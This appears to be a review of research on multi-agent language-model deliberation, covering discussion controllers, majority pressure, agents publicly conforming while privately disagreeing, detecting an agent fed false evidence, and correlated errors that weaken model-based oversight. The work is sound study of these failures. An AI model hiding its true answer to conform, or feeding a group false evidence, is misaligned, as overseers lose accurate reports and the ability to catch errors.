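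*Consilience*, the August 2026 method of Babu and colleagues, decides after every message what the group needs next and who should speak. Each agent reports how probable it finds each answer. A controller, which does not answer the question itself, combines these reports with signs of trouble in the transcript, such as repetition or high confidence without new evidence. It then chooses one of four requests:

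- *Challenge* asks for evidence against the leading answer.
- *Clarify* asks an agent to explain why it disagrees.
- *Seek evidence* asks for a relevant fact that nobody has shared yet.
- *Route* asks an agent that has said little for the facts that best separate the options.

Challenges and requests to clarify go to the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's average. The other two types of request go to the agent that has spoken least, because it is assumed to be the most likely to have unshared evidence. Before the controller's chosen request enters the discussion, the system tries out all the available requests and replaces the chosen one if it scores too far below the best.

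With 12 models, the best controller averaged 83% on HiddenBench, compared with 26% when agents took turns. This controller, a set of fixed rules, slightly outperformed both a language model and a small trained network in the same role. Accuracy fell the most when the controller no longer called on agents that had said little, so this step seems to matter a great deal.

Babu and colleagues also prove a statistical guarantee on how close each request comes to the best available one, as measured by the system's own score, but this does not guarantee a correct answer. Trying out every request makes *Consilience* require much more computation than the protocol of Li and colleagues, which gives every agent the same instructions. No one has compared the two methods directly on the same models, so it is unclear whether the extra computation is worthwhile.

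### Facts that fade and errors that stay

Agents can mention a fact early in a discussion and later stop mentioning it. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided the facts of moral dilemmas and news stories among agents with opposing initial positions and checked which facts still appeared in their messages after each of three rounds. When all GPT-4.1 agents could read one another's messages, 53.5% of the critical facts in the dilemmas and 67.8% of those in the news stories had disappeared by the last round. With Qwen 3.5, the losses were 21.7% and 28.3%. The measure counts a fact as lost if no agent repeats it in the final messages, so a lost fact may still have influenced an agent earlier, although anyone who reads only the group's conclusions will not find it.

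A group can also reach a correct decision without correcting a false claim. In *Right Answers, Wrong States* (October 2026), Wan, Wu and colleagues gave one agent false evidence, put more false claims in the notes that all agents shared, and tested the groups on medical and disaster-response questions. Across seven GPT, Gemini and Qwen models, the groups answered 64.7% of the questions correctly, but they identified the agent with the false evidence only 14.3% of the time. They scored 43.1% on reconstructing the true facts and leaving out the false ones.

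The groups often succeeded because the question did not depend on the false claims. To test a task that did, the researchers asked for a full clinical plan in 100 medical cases where the answer was right but false information remained. In 43 of them, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the true facts.

Dividing the evidence among agents hurt performance even without any false claims. On one set of medical questions, GPT-4o's score for reconstructing the facts fell from 88.2% to 58.0%, while its rate of correct answers fell only from 94.3% to 87.8%, so an overseer who checked only the answers would have missed most of the loss.

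The same researchers propose a repair called ReGround. It looks for two agents whose evidence conflicts, asks the others for evidence on each side, and marks the less supported agent as a suspect. After repeating this several times, it compares the suspects' claims with evidence from the remaining agents to decide which source is unreliable. It then checks each shared fact against the trusted sources, discards any they do not support, and answers from the rest. With GPT-5 on the same set of medical questions, ReGround raised identification of the unreliable source from 10.9% to 55.6% and reconstruction of the facts from 33.2% to 78.7%. Correct answers rose only from 86.2% to 88.9%.

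### When one honest agent holds the decisive fact

In the online shop, only the disk agent can see the log entry showing that the disk became read-only at 14:02. If it mentions the entry 30% of the time, the group can use that evidence to correct the processor agent's diagnosis at most 30% of the time, however well the agents reason. Adding agents without access to the log would not raise that limit. Adding a second agent that can read the log would raise it to 51%, if the two decide independently whether to mention the entry. Some overlap in what agents can see is therefore useful even when all of them are honest.

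The overseer can also rely less on the agents to decide what to share. If the private evidence is short, a program can show it to every agent before any of them gives an opinion, as forced disclosure did in HiddenBench. A disk log may be too long for that, in which case the overseer can have each agent report facts before verdicts, call on agents that have said little, and ask the disk agent which entries in its log an overload would not explain. The last request helps because the disk agent may not realise that the read-only entry matters or that the others can't see it. A running list of reported facts, each with its source, would keep the entry visible in later rounds.

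These measures depend on the disk agent answering honestly about its log. Listing a fact also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, since agents may keep a dissenting conclusion to themselves. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) studies this problem by collecting private answers alongside public ones.

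## How agents change their answers under majority pressure

After the disk agent mentions its log entry, the other two agents can drop their view that an overload brought the shop down. They can also keep that view, and the disk agent may give in to them. Language models do all of these things in experiments, which is partly why researchers have disagreed about whether discussion helps.

### Discussion, or better counting?

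The early results favoured discussion. Besides arithmetic, Du and colleagues gave their three copies of ChatGPT-3.5 a set of grade-school maths problems. The success rate was 77.0% for a single copy, 81.0% with a vote and 85.0% after two rounds of discussion. On exam questions from many subjects, the figures were 63.9%, 67.0% and 71.1%. Each figure is uncertain by about four points, so neither comparison is decisive alone. Discussion can also reach a correct answer that no copy gave at first, which a vote on the first answers cannot do. On the sum 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26, three copies first answered 236, −214 and 210, and then all settled on the correct answer, 160.

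Choi and colleagues traced some of discussion's apparent advantage over voting to the program that Du and colleagues used to extract each agent's final answer from its text, which sometimes missed correct answers. With that program, Qwen2.5-7B agents scored 75.3% on the grade-school problems after discussion and 67.0% in a vote. When Choi and colleagues made every agent end with its answer in a fixed format, voting did better, scoring 94.0% compared with 88.7% for discussion. With three GPT-4 agents, voting and discussion scored within two points of each other on all four benchmarks.

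### Why the average belief may not move

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why discussion might add so little. They model an agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so the agent gives the right answer 60% of the time. Five such agents each draw an answer and announce it, and every agent adds a matching ball to its urn for each answer announced, including its own.

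On average, three of the five announcements are right. The urn then holds six right balls out of ten, which is still 60%. In any particular discussion the belief does move. If four agents happen to be right it rises to 70%, and if only two are right it falls to 50%, but these movements cancel out on average. In general, an agent that starts with *S* balls, a share *p* of them right, and hears *n* answers that are each right with probability *p*, can expect a new share of

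(*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*

A quantity like this, whose expected next value always equals its current value, is called a *martingale*. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example.

Discussion can make the final vote slightly worse in this model. Five agents that vote without discussion, each right 60% of the time, produce a correct majority about 68% of the time. After one round of discussion, all five have the same urn, so an unlucky set of announcements misleads them all, and the vote is right about 67% of the time.

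The proof requires that each agent's belief equal the average belief of itself and the agents it hears. Identical agents that all hear one another meet this condition. The proof also assumes that agents count answers and never weigh the reasons behind them, so nothing in the model could move them towards the correct answer. The average accuracy of individual agents did stay nearly flat on most of the benchmarks, with exceptions such as formal logic, where the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B agents fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth.

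To test how much a bias towards correct answers would help, Choi and colleagues made every agent keep a correct answer once it had given one. This raised average accuracy on the seven benchmarks after five rounds from about 71% to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for voting. But a real system can't use this method, because it has no certain way to identify the correct answers. When the researchers protected or promoted the majority's answer instead, discussion reached at most 76.3%, about the same as voting.

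Other researchers have proved that belief does drift towards the truth if agents have some way of telling good answers from bad ones. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents can use each other's stated confidence, provided that confident agents are more often right. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), training helps agents tell the difference by improving how they criticise what they read. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Hu and colleagues proved that if one agent gives a response that strongly supports the truth, expected accuracy rises in the next round. These results don't contradict the martingale proof, because they drop its assumption that agents only count each other's answers.

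### Correct agents that give in

Agents can also do worse than the urn model predicts. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which differ a lot in ability. Nobody told any agent to mislead, so the misaligned views were ordinary mistakes. Each group voted before discussion and again after two rounds of it. The second vote was less accurate in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and task, including all ten groups on common-sense questions. The table shows the percentage of correct votes before and after discussion for four groups.

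| Group | Common sense | Exam questions | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral-7B | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| Two Llama-3.1-8B, one Mistral-7B | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Many of the changes are within the margin of error of about two points on each figure. The drops of seven or eight points are less likely to be noise. More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Agents that had resisted the majority in the first round gave in to it more often in the second.

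Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. This did not make them noticeably less likely to give up correct answers, and in many cases they did so more often. The agents may already have been trying to answer correctly and treated disagreement as a sign that they were wrong. That is sensible when the other agents are equally capable, but not when they are weaker. The type of question probably matters too. In one common-sense question, the agents must choose what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, from options that include "wearing out" and "falling apart". No calculation can settle that, so an agent has little with which to defend its answer when two others disagree.

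### When a wrong majority gives way

Discussion did much better on puzzles whose answers agents can check. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and a spy, who may do either. Each agent first worked alone to determine every character's role. The agents then discussed the characters one at a time and revised their answers after each discussion. At the end they voted on each role, and a supervising model broke ties.

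On puzzles with four characters, the vote gave a fully correct solution 17.3% of the time before discussion and 69.3% after it. With eight characters, this rate rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. The tie-breaker can't explain all of the improvement, because the individual agents also improved, from 35.3% to 77.1% on the four-character puzzles. The vote before discussion did worse than the average agent, probably because the teams mixed strong and weak models and the weak ones outvoted the strong ones.

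Wrong majorities were still hard to shift. Agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When they began in a wrong majority, Gemini-2.5-flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, one of the weakest models, in only 3.6%. Such corrections were rare, but they contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change. Wu and colleagues also had another model rate the agents' arguments. Agents that followed the highly rated arguments were right over 90% of the time, while most of those that did not were right less than 55% of the time. Following good arguments may not have caused the higher accuracy, since stronger models may be better both at following good arguments and at finding the right answer.

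In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether agents respond to reasons. They paired correct and incorrect arguments of equal length, removed every mention of the answer, and showed them to Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B on two benchmarks. In all four combinations of model and benchmark, the correct argument left the model more inclined towards the right answer than the incorrect one did. An agent that only counted answers, as in the urn model, would not have shown this difference, because the arguments contained no answers to count.

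Discussion can therefore beat a vote, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it must gain more correct answers than it loses. Its net gain is the share of questions where a correct minority prevails, plus the share where the group finds a right answer that nobody had at first, minus the share where a correct majority is lost. In one test, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B answered 300 exam questions. At the start, the majority was right on 72.3% of them, and at least one agent was right on 84.0%. After five rounds, both figures were 76.3%. The majority's accuracy had risen four points, but on at least 7.7% of the questions, no agent still gave the correct answer that at least one had given at first. An overseer can still find these lost answers in a record of the agents' first answers, but not in the final round alone.

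In October 2026, ordinary discussion among Qwen3-4B agents averaged 74.8% across eight sets of questions, modestly better than the 71.6% for a vote among 20 separate answers that used the same computation. Most of that gap came from one set of 60 moral questions. Without it, the averages are 78.3% and 77.5%.

### How much withholding a group can survive

So far, an agent's public answer has stood for its view. But agents may also be *withholding*, which means publicly giving the majority's answer while privately giving a different one. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, built a mathematical model of groups in which this happens. Each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement, and either can be right or wrong. In every round, an agent sees what others stated in the round before and compares the majority's answer with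 its own belief. If the two match, it states its belief. If they differ, four rates determine what happens:

- With probability *c*, the withholding rate, the agent states the majority's answer instead of its own.
- An agent that has done so comes to believe that answer with probability *a*, the internalization rate.
- An agent that states its own belief may reconsider. The probability is *ρ* if every statement it sees disagrees with it, and proportionally less if only some do.
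- An agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability *r*.

Agents who agree with the majority can also reconsider if they see some dissent, so a few correct agents can persuade the rest.

Suppose that only 100 agents in a very large group are right, and let *a* = 0.5, *ρ* = 1 and *r* = 0.8. If *c* = 0.3, then 30 of the 100 withhold their answer, and half of those, 15, come to believe the wrong one. The other 70 state their answer. They see only disagreement, so all of them reconsider, and 20%, or 14, end up wrong. But their statements also lead some of the wrong agents to reconsider, and about 56 of those switch to the right answer. The correct minority grows from 100 to about 127.

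If *c* = 0.7, then 70 agents withhold their views, and 35 of them adopt the wrong answer. The other 30 speak up and win over only 24 agents from the majority, while 6 of the 30 change to the wrong answer. The minority shrinks from 100 to 83, even though the agents reason as well as before, because fewer of them say what they think.

Speaking up therefore wins over a proportion *ρr* of the agents who speak and loses *ρ*(1 − *r*). The difference is the net correction rate, *γ* = *ρ*(2*r* − 1), which is 0.6 here. A small correct minority is multiplied in each round by

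Λ = *c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)(1 + *γ*) = 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*

This gives 1.27 for *c* = 0.3 and 0.83 for *c* = 0.7. The calculation ignores a delay, since agents respond to statements from the previous round. Allowing for it slows the growth to about 18% a round and the decline to about 13%, but does not change the point where one turns into the other. That point is where Λ = 1, so the gains from speaking up, (1 − *c*)*γ*, exactly balance the losses from withholding, *ca*. Solving for *c* gives the critical withholding rate:

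*c\** = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

With these numbers, *c\** is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. Below this threshold, even a small correct minority can eventually win over the group. Above it, a small correct minority dies out, and the group ends up right only if enough agents start out correct. If agents never come to believe the answers they give for show, then *a* = 0 and *c\** = 1, so a correct minority can grow as long as some of its members speak up. If reconsidering is no better than a coin toss, then *γ* = 0 and no amount of openness helps a correct minority grow.

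### Testing nine models

In August and September 2026, Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.6-luna, Gemini-3.8-flash, Qwen3.8-27B and the much older GPT-4o-mini. Groups of five copies of a model, none told to lie, had to choose the better of two job candidates by counting the positive findings about each. In this hidden-profile task, every agent read a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Up to three agents also had enough private findings to see that the stronger candidate was better, while the others would need to hear more to see this.

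In each of three rounds, an agent published a recommendation and could share one private finding. The researchers then asked the agent in a separate request for its own answer, and said that no other agent would see it. They compared these answers with the public ones to estimate *c*, *a* and *γ* for each model.

The instructions also varied. In one version, agents were asked for honest answers and told that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". In another, they were told that the team valued agreement, that contradicting the group had negative consequences, and that cohesion would count in their evaluation. Agents gave in to the majority least often under the honesty instruction and most often under the cohesion instruction. Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, discussion helped less when a group's withholding rate was further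 above its critical rate.

Models that reason at length before answering withheld less than the others but still exceeded their critical rate under every instruction, because their private answers usually moved to the majority's side along with their public ones. When the researchers turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting in six models, withholding did not change consistently, but net correction and the gain from discussion rose in all six. The reasoning models had also mostly shared findings that supported their current choice. GPT-4o-mini shared more of the decisive evidence and so gained more from discussion, although it used that evidence less well. More reasoning can therefore make an agent better at defending a wrong initial answer.

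To test whether withholding causes the loss, Mansuri and colleagues wrote down their predictions and then controlled which answers were made public in four models. When they replaced every public answer with the majority's, the gain from discussion almost vanished. When they made the private answers public instead, only GPT-4o-mini gained more. The other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private, so an instruction to speak up can't do much for them.

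### Has the agent been pressured or persuaded?

A private answer is a second output produced under a different instruction, not a direct view of what a language model believes, and Mansuri and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The estimates of *a* and *γ* also depend on how the agent is asked. If it gives both answers in one reply, a round that would have counted as internalization can count as withholding instead. The weaker models sometimes changed their private answers even when nobody had disagreed or shared anything new.

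The estimated withholding rate also captures more than withholding. It counts every round in which an agent publicly sides with the majority after privately disagreeing in the round before. An agent that changed its mind after hearing new evidence would count as withholding, and its new private answer would count as internalization. In the reasoning models, the evidence presented supported the majority in most of these rounds, and the private answer had also changed. Those agents may have been persuaded by misleading evidence rather than pressured into agreement. Clear differences between public and private answers appeared mainly in GPT-4o-mini and under the cohesive instruction.

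The remedy depends on why agents adopt the majority's answer. If they are hiding their dissent, collecting their answers privately reveals it. But if the evidence shared so far has misled them, their private answers will be wrong too, and the group needs the missing facts.

The estimates of net correction have a similar problem. The model assumes that agents reconsider more when they see more dissent. The researchers tested this by shuffling the dissent among agents in the transcripts, and found the pattern in only a minority of cases. So *γ* measures how many more agents moved towards the right answer than away from it, but not whether dissent moved them.

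### How far this explains the conflicting results

The withholding model may explain why earlier studies disagreed. With no withholding and no net correction, Λ is 1, so a correct minority neither grows nor shrinks on average, much as in the urn model of Choi and colleagues. In logic puzzles and sums, an agent can check a colleague's argument, so net correction should be high and a correct minority can win. On the common-sense questions that Wynn and colleagues used, arguments are less conclusive and isolated agents often gave in, which would lower net correction and raise the other two rates. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the earlier studies did not collect the private answers needed to estimate the rates. The difference in how programs read the answers is also unrelated to withholding.

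Mansuri and colleagues found the expected pattern again on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses. The pattern was unclear on MuSiQue, where agents must combine facts from several documents. Net correction on MuSiQue was negative in every case, so the model predicted no recovery, but discussion still helped. One reason is that the wrong answers differed from each other, so no single one could win a majority. Another is that documents stayed visible after an agent shared them.

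The second reason points to the model's main weakness for groups with divided information, which is that it tracks only whether each statement is right or wrong, not the evidence given with it. On several tasks, groups that started with a wrong majority recovered more often than the model predicted when private facts became part of the shared evidence. The disk agent's log entry could have that effect. The formula for *c\** also requires every agent to see at least three others, so it does not strictly apply to the shop's group of three.

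The model also assumes that each agent starts out right or wrong independently of the others. But copies of one language model may share a misconception from their training data, so there may be no correct minority to speak up. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, prove that discussion among similar models can converge on the majority's opinion, and that a shared misconception is then likely to win.

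## Why agents' errors must be independent, and how far they are

A shared misconception does harm even before the agents talk, because it removes the main reason for asking several of them. The Marquis de Condorcet stated that reason mathematically in his *jury theorem* of 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's conditions: an odd number of voters choose between two answers, they are all equally likely to be right, that chance is better than one half, and they err independently. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

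### Five agents that are right 70% of the time

With five independent agents that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

With 25 such agents, the figure is 98%.

Now suppose that on half of the questions all five agents follow the same rule of thumb, so they are either all right or all wrong. Each agent is still right 70% of the time, but on those questions the majority vote is no more accurate than a single agent. The majority's overall accuracy falls to about 77%, the average of 70% on those questions and 84% on the rest. Adding more agents can't raise it above 85%, because even if the vote were always right on the other half, accuracy on these questions would stay at 70%.

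If each agent is right less than 50% of the time, larger groups do worse. When each is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 25 only 15%. Agents that face a hidden profile start out below 50%.

A good average can hide such questions. Suppose agents are right 90% of the time on two thirds of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Their average is again 70%. Even if they answer every question independently, a majority vote of five is right only 72% of the time. A very large group would get every misleading question wrong and the others right, so its accuracy would be 67%, lower than a single agent's.

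No agent in this example copied another, yet two of them are both wrong on 17% of the questions. Each is wrong on 30%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9%. The extra 8 points arise because the same questions are hard for both agents. In general, the extra overlap equals the covariance between the two agents' error rates across questions, a result that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) attributes to Eckhardt and Lee, who worked on software reliability.

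### How many independent voices a group has

Researchers often summarise this overlap as an *effective group size*:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The formula comes from averaging, where the mean of *n* correlated estimates varies as much as the mean of *n*<sub>eff</sub> independent ones. The five agents that share a rule of thumb half the time have a *ρ* of 0.5, so they count as 1.7 independent agents. Adding more such agents never raises the effective size above 1/*ρ*, which is 2 in this case.

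The formula assumes that all agents have the same error rate and that every pair is equally correlated. It also describes the spread of an average, so it can mislead when applied to a vote. The agents with the misleading questions have a *ρ* of about 0.38 and an effective size of 2.0, which is higher than 1.7, but their vote is right 72% of the time instead of 77%. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) explains that, in groups of three, the result of a vote also depends on how often all three agents are right together, which the correlations between pairs don't determine.

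It may be more useful to know how often every agent is wrong at once, since no vote can recover the right answer then. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, June 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. These shared failures limit any method that picks one of the models' answers, but a discussion can sometimes reach a correct answer that no agent gave at first.

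*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) also points out that correlated errors make unanimity weaker evidence that an answer is right. When five independent agents, each right 70% of the time, all agree, they are right 99% of the time. If on half of the questions they are instead all right or all wrong together, still with a 70% chance of being right, they agree much more often, but a unanimous answer is right only 74% of the time.

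### How often models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both answer correctly. To exclude this kind of agreement, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

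Some of this excess would arise even among agents with nothing in common. If one wrong option attracts 70% of those who err and the other two attract 15% each, two independent agents that both err will pick the same option 54% of the time. A tempting wrong answer is still a problem for a group, but it is a property of the question, so agreement on it is weak evidence that the models are similar.

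Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (May 2026) found an even more alarming-looking correlation, averaging 0.77 between the errors of two models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

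That conclusion is too strong. Every forecaster's error is negative or zero when an event happens and positive or zero when it doesn't, so the outcome alone makes their errors correlate. If half of the events happened, two people who each picked random numbers between 0% and 100% would have an error correlation of 0.75. All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared tendency.

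*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem more carefully. Fifteen small models made rough estimates of quantities, and their errors could have correlated just because errors vary with the size of the true number. After the researchers removed that trend, the correlations were still between 0.60 and 0.69, which means the models tended to miss the same items in the same direction.

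*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and found that they also made many of the same mistakes. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their combined vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, practically the same as the best single model, Qwen3-32B, at 71.8%. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 94%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

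Kohli estimates that difficulty explains only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 14% with a finer breakdown. But Kohli measures an item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it. If an item can be easy for people but hard for every model, the calculation would attribute the models' shared trouble with it to something other than difficulty.

### Looking inside the models

Two models could give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. If so, their internal activity might offer a more independent check than their answers. In November 2026, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* by having 15 open models judge the same true and false claims. They also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether a claim is true.

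They measured *false agreement*, the share of false claims that both members of a pair accept. If the two accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then

false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. False agreement was 13.3% with the models' own answers, adjusted so that they accepted as many claims as the probes did, and 9.1% with the probes. The probes did better because they made fewer mistakes. The correlation between mistakes did not fall, at 0.25 for the answers and 0.28 for the probes.

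Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The check could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. It misses errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

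### Do stronger models err more alike?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They measured similarity with a score called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent and just as accurate:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

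Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If they were independent, they would agree on about 65.3% of the questions, almost always because both were right. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is (80 − 65.3)/(100 − 65.3), or roughly 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The real score uses the probabilities each model gives to the options, so it also reflects how confident the models are.

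Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both sets of questions they used. Kim and colleagues also found that pairs of more accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even after allowing for shared developers.

Question difficulty alone could produce this pattern. Suppose two strong models each miss 10 questions out of 100. They will share one miss on average if their misses are spread at random over all 100 questions, but five if the misses are spread at random over the same 20 hard questions, even if the models are otherwise unrelated. CAPA is calculated as if misses were equally likely on every question, so it would count the four extra shared misses as similarity. Goel and colleagues found similarity only slightly higher on harder questions,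 which suggests that difficulty is not the main cause, though they call this analysis preliminary.

Mistakes in the answer key are another possible cause. When the key is wrong, the strongest models all give the right answer and are all marked wrong. As a model improves, these cases make up more of its apparent errors. In the study of rough estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible errors in the key, and removing them hardly changed the results. But that study used small models, which make many real mistakes.

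*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) is a contrary case. It gave 12 models common-sense questions with a built-in trap. The five pairs whose failures overlapped most consisted entirely of weaker open models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the pairs that overlapped least. But the comparison did not adjust for accuracy, and a model that rarely fails has few failures that can overlap with another model's.

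More recent work helps separate the effect of the models from that of the questions. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou measured how differently 38 models write. They ran a compression program on pairs of replies to ordinary chat prompts. Two replies share a lot of structure if they compress much better together than separately. The researchers then subtracted whatever the replies' length and mix of characters could explain.

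On all ten benchmarks, pairs of models whose writing styles differed more gave the same wrong answer less often, after controlling for the models' accuracy, the meaning of their replies, and how tempting each wrong answer was to the other models. The average correlation was a modest −0.22, and it shrank to −0.11 with a better measure of meaning. Still, hard questions alone would not make the style of two models' chat replies predict which mistakes they share on unrelated tests, so some of the overlap must come from the models themselves. It is less certain whether the overlap keeps growing as models improve, because Tieman and Markou did not test that and the studies that did used models from 2025 or earlier.

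### Does it help to mix models?

The obvious remedy is to build the group from different companies' models. The table shows how strongly errors correlate in pairs of models from the same family (one developer or line) and in pairs from different families. It includes results from *SynthAVE* (2026), in which models checked product descriptions.

| Study | Task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
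| Chen | Mix of standard tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | Product descriptions | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True or false claims, read by one type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Mixing model families lowers the correlation between agents' errors every time, but rarely by much. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's test were all from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Ghanem plausibly attributes this similarity to developers training on overlapping public text, sometimes building on the same base models, and tuning their systems against the same tests.

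Even a real drop in correlation may reduce shared errors only slightly. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and have an error correlation of 0.36. By the formula above, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found that, with one type of probe, pairs from different families had 8.9% false agreement, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Adding a weaker model for variety can easily add more shared errors than the lower correlation removes.

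Choosing models by measured differences works somewhat better than choosing by company. Tieman and Markou picked groups of five models whose writing differed most and compared them with equally accurate groups. Under majority voting, the groups picked for their differences gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the others, and 72.4 right answers, compared with 71.6. This method needs no answer key, so an overseer could use it before knowing what the agents will get wrong.

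### Missing facts and shared misreadings

Agents can make the same mistake because they all lack a fact, or because they all misread the facts they have. In the online shop example, if all three agents saw only the processor's records, they would probably all blame traffic, and giving one of them the disk's log would help. But if training had taught all three to treat a read-only disk as a side effect of overload, the agent with the disk's log would blame traffic too.

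Dividing the evidence can make only the first kind of mistake more independent. Suppose each agent is wrong on 30% of questions. On 10% of questions, all the agents share a misreading, and the other 20 points come from gaps in what each agent knows. If those gaps are unrelated, a majority vote of five agents is right 83% of the time, almost as often as if all their errors were independent. But because of the shared misreadings, adding agents and sources can never raise the group's accuracy above 90%.

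One model can make partly different mistakes when it works from different material. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used a single model to identify which speakers at council meetings were members of the public, and presented the recordings to it in three ways. Each version alone was right 84.7% to 86.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the three was right 87.7% of the time. If the errors had been fully independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time, so most of the mistakes were shared by all three versions.

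Shared misreadings are easiest to see when every agent has all the information. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write the same program from the same complete document. The program decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The 48 programs that passed an initial test came from several companies' models and used three programming languages. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, rather than the roughly 115 times expected if their failures were independent. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous passages in the document.

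Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, and a vote of three failed on 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), however, Ghanem reports that votes of five delivered less than half the gain expected from independent programs.

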